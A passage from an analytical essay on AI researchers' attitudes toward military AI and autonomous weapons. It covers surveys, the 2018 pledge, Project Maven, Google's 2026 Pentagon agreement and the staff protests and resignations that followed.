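RAND's summary concludes that most "U.S. AI experts" don't oppose the department's basic mission. That label overstates the respondents' expertise, because the study recruited people by employer, degree or job title, and many software engineers never work on AI. Comfort also differs from willingness, since an engineer can be comfortable with the army using a targeting system but never want to build one. CSET makes the same distinction but treats its own willingness question as a measure of behaviour, which is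 generous because nobody in either survey had to turn down a contract.

### Money for military AI

The largest of these surveys, and the least related to weapons, was run by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. In 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. They reported a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but their analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters worked at universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States and 8% in China. The team published a full report, *Visions, values, voices*, in 2025, followed by the 2026 paper.

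Respondents were less enthusiastic about funding military AI than about funding healthcare or education, but this doesn't show how willing they were to build weapons. A researcher might think armies already have enough money, or prefer to fund hospitals. She might also want her government to spend more on military AI but leave the work to others. Respondents worked in 92 countries, so they were not all thinking of the same army.

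O'Donovan and colleagues asked people, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most, and sorted 3,718 replies into about fifty categories, none of them specifically for weapons or war. The nearest is geopolitics, meaning international competition or conflict driven by AI, with 0.2% of replies, or about seven people. Some worries about weapons must be under "malicious use" (10.6%), where the sample reply mentions armed forces. Still, few researchers seem to have named autonomous weapons as their main worry. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because researchers can strongly oppose these weapons and worry more about something else, but it suggests that much of the opposition comes out only when researchers are asked about it.

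### How much of the conflict is left

Most of the apparent conflict between the surveys disappears when you sort the answers by what the AI would be doing.

| What the AI would do | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target and fire on its own | Zhang and colleagues | 74% opposed researchers working on it |
| Use lethal force unsupervised | CSET, on RAND's survey | 71% uncomfortable |
| Help American soldiers fight, through headsets | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing to work on it |
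| Any Defense Department project | Aiken and colleagues | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral |
| Manage military logistics | Zhang and colleagues | 44% in favour, 14% against |
| Predict weather for American disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing to work on it |

The rows come from different questions, so 74% and 71% are close partly by coincidence. But the surveys found that large majorities object to machines that kill on their own, and that far fewer people object to military work as such. CSET's figure of under a quarter is the closest thing to an estimate of how many would refuse all military work, and it is probably too high, because many of those respondents would be more willing to work on something with no role in combat.

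Differences between the samples probably explain less, because academics and people in industry were almost equally opposed to lethal autonomous weapons in 2019.

Vague wording can make people look more willing to support military work than they are. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2019 BuzzFeed News survey in which 59% of tech workers agreed that tech companies should work with the US government on "military projects". The same share of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyze drone footage. BuzzFeed published little about its method, so the comparison is rough, but people who hear only "military projects" may well picture something milder than Maven.

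Many respondents disliked both headsets for soldiers and targeting recommendations for officers, even though a person stays in control in each case. Their discomfort seems to grow as the work gets closer to killing, and to be greatest when no person makes the decision. A treaty that banned only fully autonomous weapons would leave some of them unhappy.

Members of the public react in much the same way. *Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and automation. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force ranked last in every country, though even the lowest-ranked use can have many supporters. Researchers' dislike of these weapons is therefore not unique to their profession. They differ more from the public in their distrust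 of the military. CSET's respondents, like the researchers surveyed in 2019, trusted the US military with AI less than the American public did.

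## The 2018 pledge and how researchers acted when employers took military work

The signatories of the 2015 letter asked governments for a ban but made no commitment about their own work. In 2018 the same organisers asked researchers to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which commits signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the design, production, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

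Signatories of the 2018 pledge object morally to letting machines make decisions to kill for which other people, or nobody, will be culpable. They also have a practical concern that one group acting alone could start the arms race the 2015 letter warned about. They still call for international laws, and they present their promise as a stopgap until those laws exist.

Max Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, at the same annual conference where Russell and Walsh had launched the letter. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed. Russell, Walsh, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis signed as individuals, and Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures, less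 than a sixth of the letter's total. People seem more willing to ask governments for a rule than to bind themselves, although the letter has had three more years to collect signatures.

### What the pledge leaves open

Signing takes a name typed into a web form. The pledge has no penalty for breaking it, and nobody has the job of checking.

Like the letter, the pledge doesn't cover weapons that leave the decision to kill to a person, and its organisers also exclude systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory can therefore work on missile defence, or on software that recommends human targets to an officer, without breaking the pledge. The pledge also doesn't cover surveillance, logistics or taking defence money.

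The hardest word to interpret in the pledge is "support". The pledge has no rule for dual-use research such as image recognition. It also doesn't settle what a signatory should do if her employer sells a general-purpose AI model to an army, a question that may have seemed like a technicality in 2018.

### KAIST and Project Maven

Earlier in 2018, dozens of AI and robotics researchers had boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over reports that it was working with a defence firm on software for "AI-based" missiles. Meyer (2018) reports in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that KAIST denied working on killer robots and promised to do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The researchers then called off the boycott. They gave up little to get this promise, probably because a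 research university needs outside collaborators more than any one of them needs it. But the promise leaves KAIST free to work on missiles that a person controls, and "meaningful human control" is as vague here as it was in the 2015 letter.

At Google, the objectors were employees, who had more to lose. They wanted the company to leave Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage as part of the Pentagon's targeting process. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands signed a petition and several people resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

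Google also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them. The weapons promise was broader than the pledge because it covered weapons under full human control, but narrower because it did not cover general-purpose models, whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, even if an army uses them to pick targets.

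After Google left Maven, Palantir and other contractors took over the work. These contractors included Anthropic until recently, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

### Google drops the promise

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions from its principles. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He had signed the 2018 pledge, and he and his co-founders had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes.

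Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed." In a later interview, he said he wanted to work with governments because the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer assume that democratic values would win. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He said the principles still included respect for international law and human rights.

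Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, disputes this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), arguing that a real principle has to bind you beforehand, even if breaking it later seems worthwhile. Hassabis's statement fairly describes the weighing test, but the list of forbidden applications is gone. Under the 2018 principles, an engineer could know before taking a job that Google would refuse to build a weapon, whereas now she has to wait to see how management weighs it.

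### What researchers at rival laboratories did for Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the contracts cover prototypes for uses from "warfighting" to logistics. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

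Researchers at competing laboratories, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, arguing as experts that its concerns were legitimate. Eighteen came from Google DeepMind, and Turner recruited eight of them. He also approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2018 pledge, who signed the brief too. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google didn't.

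Turner was less successful outside the companies. At a conference in Paris that February, by his account, he asked Stuart Russell for a public statement, and Russell agreed to try to organise one if time allowed. From the stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". But the association whose steering committee Russell chairs never held the member poll it had announced, and it issued no statement. Turner finds this hard to forgive because Russell had led the campaign against these weapons for a decade. This is only Turner's side, and the association gave him reasons for the delay, including the short deadline.

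### The 2026 agreement

Inside Google, Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed red lines on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He says it got about 250 signatures, while Transformer reports over 100. In April more than 600 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

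Google signed anyway, on 27 April. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. Both sides agree that the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not" be used for either without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. These terms come from a news report that, according to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters could not verify.

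If the wording is accurate, it restrains the Pentagon very little. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, and that autonomous targeting can be lawful in some circumstances. "Appropriate" is also undefined, as "meaningful" was.

However, Google did not agree to build an autonomous weapon. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that today's large language models are too slow and big to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for future systems. Those limits offer some reassurance about drones, but less about target selection, since a model can pick targets from a data centre.

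Many staff learned of the deal from the news. According to Transformer, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to hold that job. He was still working there when Turner published his essay in July.

### The people who left, and what they objected to

Turner resigned over the Pentagon deal, but he had begun his campaign in January, after Homeland Security officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He turned to the deal in February.

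Turner accepts some military work. His 25 pages of proposed contract terms would have required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. They would have allowed missile defence, logistics, research, and intelligence analysis within the profiling limits. He signed the letter against classified contracts because he preferred a line in the wrong place to no line at all. Hassabis passed his proposal to two senior policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment. Turner thinks he would have stayed "a few more months" if Google hadn't signed the deal, so it may have hastened a departure he was already considering.

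Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on electricity grids, had wider objections. In Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she says she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She stopped working the day after the April agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her doubts had started with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. In Breese (2026), *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she is reported to have come to call her own work "building the nice face of the devil". Google says its work with Israel isn't aimed at sensitive or classified military workloads. Liguori also told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good. A binding clause on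 autonomous weapons would probably not have kept her at the company, though it might have satisfied Turner, at least for a while.

The other protests were similarly mixed. The 2024 demonstrations against Nimbus, after which Google fired more than two dozen employees, were about a particular war. Dean's best-known public remarks in February 2026 were about mass surveillance, which he said violates the US Constitution, though he also reaffirmed his weapons pledge. Most of these people would probably refuse to build autonomous weapons, but it would be wrong to count all of them as refusing.

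In the 2019 survey, 31% of those asked said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to research such weapons. In July 2026 Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the Pentagon deal, René Mayrhofer, an Android security director. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that Mayrhofer considered his decision "unavoidable". By August, several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). These resignations are far below 31%, but the comparison is rough because selling a general-purpose model to the Pentagon isn't the same as deciding to research a weapon, and some people may have left quietly.

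Dean left in August to found a startup with three colleagues. Turner credits him with keeping his pledge, but acknowledges that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon. Dean spoke of the fun and freedom of a startup.

Whether the other signatories at DeepMind have broken the pledge depends on what counts as "support". Turner argues that they have broken it, because they are building the best AI they can for a company that has given up its power to stop a military from using that AI in these weapons. An obvious reply is that failing to prohibit a use isn't the same as supporting it. On Turner's reading, people who make chips or cloud software for the same customer would also be supporting the weapons. But if "support" excludes failing to prohibit a use, almost nobody at a general-purpose AI company could ever break the pledge. Turner's reading is more convincing for executives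 and for DeepMind as an organisation, because they could at least press for different terms, than for an engineer who first heard of the contract on the news.

### Management's case

In *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson called providing access to its commercial models on standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Google still believed, the spokesperson added, that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Most researchers in the surveys would have little objection to the kinds of work the spokesperson listed, but the agreement isn't limited to them.

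TechSpot reports that Hassabis had told staff in January that he was comfortable with more national security work, and that it made sense to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. After failing to win DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure within Google, he concluded that strict limits set years in advance would probably be the wrong ones, and that a governance board might fail in a crisis anyway. He preferred to earn trust and be "at the table" when a decision came up.

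Turner answers that Hassabis took part in negotiating this agreement and that nothing in it is binding. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

The best evidence for management's approach is that Google withdrew on 11 February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had advanced. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review. The withdrawal came before Turner's petition, so the company can evidently still turn down weapons work without a staff revolt. Turner grants this, but notes that an ethics review needs a known project to examine. Under the April agreement, the Pentagon doesn't have to disclose each use to Google.

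### Researchers who take the work

Some researchers openly choose weapons work. The chief scientist of the drone maker Helsing used to be co-managing director of Facebook's AI research laboratory and could presumably work almost anywhere in the field.

When American AI professionals told Aiken and colleagues why they would take Pentagon projects, they most often spoke of doing good, usually for their country. Hassabis's worry about democratic values is a version of the same reason. A researcher who thinks a democracy may have to fight can reasonably want it to have good weapons built by careful people. She can add that refusing may only change who does the work, as it did with Maven. She might even defend autonomy itself, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval is of little use once an enemy jams its radio link. This is a serious case for arming a country under attack, but a weaker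 one for letting a machine choose which people to kill, because the machine would have to tell soldiers from civilians, a problem Arkin listed as unsolved.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia take nearly the opposite view, that even researchers who never work on weapons share responsibility for what armies do with AI. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it or doing the harm directly.

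Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's main example is military funding of basic research, which scientists usually regard as research with no particular use in mind. They cite a study by Widder and colleagues of US Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that applicants for basic research money often did better if their proposals matched the department's objectives. In some calls, the department asked for long-term relationships with university researchers, or for students trained for "the defense workforce". Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic" gives scientists moral cover while their work still serves a military agenda. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want colleagues to refuse the money where they can. Where they can't, they suggest examining how their research serves the military and looking for ways to sabotage that use through collective action.

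They argue persuasively that a grant buys things besides results, such as contacts and future recruits. The argument is weaker for the papers themselves, because an army can read a published paper whoever paid for it. It also won't persuade everyone who accepts the facts. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia regard any killing as an irreparable harm, but a large majority of RAND's respondents thought force was justified in defence of the United States and its allies. Those respondents could agree that they are implicated and see nothing wrong with it.

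### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The Maven protesters won the end of one contract and a weapons promise from Google that lasted over six years. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away before. Google employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief added to their concern. Turner plausibly infers that his recruiting made the Pentagon more hesitant, but Google signed a deal with the Pentagon about seven weeks later.

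Nobody outside Google's management knows why it gave way in 2018 and held firm in 2026, so any explanation is an inference. Staff had less power in 2026. In Nolan's article, Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname, points to layoffs across the industry and to Google's closure of internal mailing lists and social network. The Nimbus firings had also shown employees that they could lose their jobs for protesting.

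Refusing had also become riskier for the company. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so if Google refused, it could expect the Pentagon to get AI elsewhere, and it might be treated as Anthropic had been. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, had speculated a year earlier that Google dropped its weapons promise because it feared the administration. Fear of punishment probably mattered more than the layoffs, but that is a guess.

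The type of product may matter most in the long run. Maven was a single project, so an engineer could refuse to join it. Gemini is Google's general-purpose model, so everyone who improves it contributes to whatever the Pentagon does with it, and the only way to avoid contributing is to leave.

Protest can still work when its target is narrower. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a campaign by Microsoft workers with helping force the company to reduce its ties to the Israeli military, after journalists revealed that an army unit was storing surveillance data about Palestinians with Microsoft's help. Those workers knew who the customer was and what it was doing, whereas Google's staff may never learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks.
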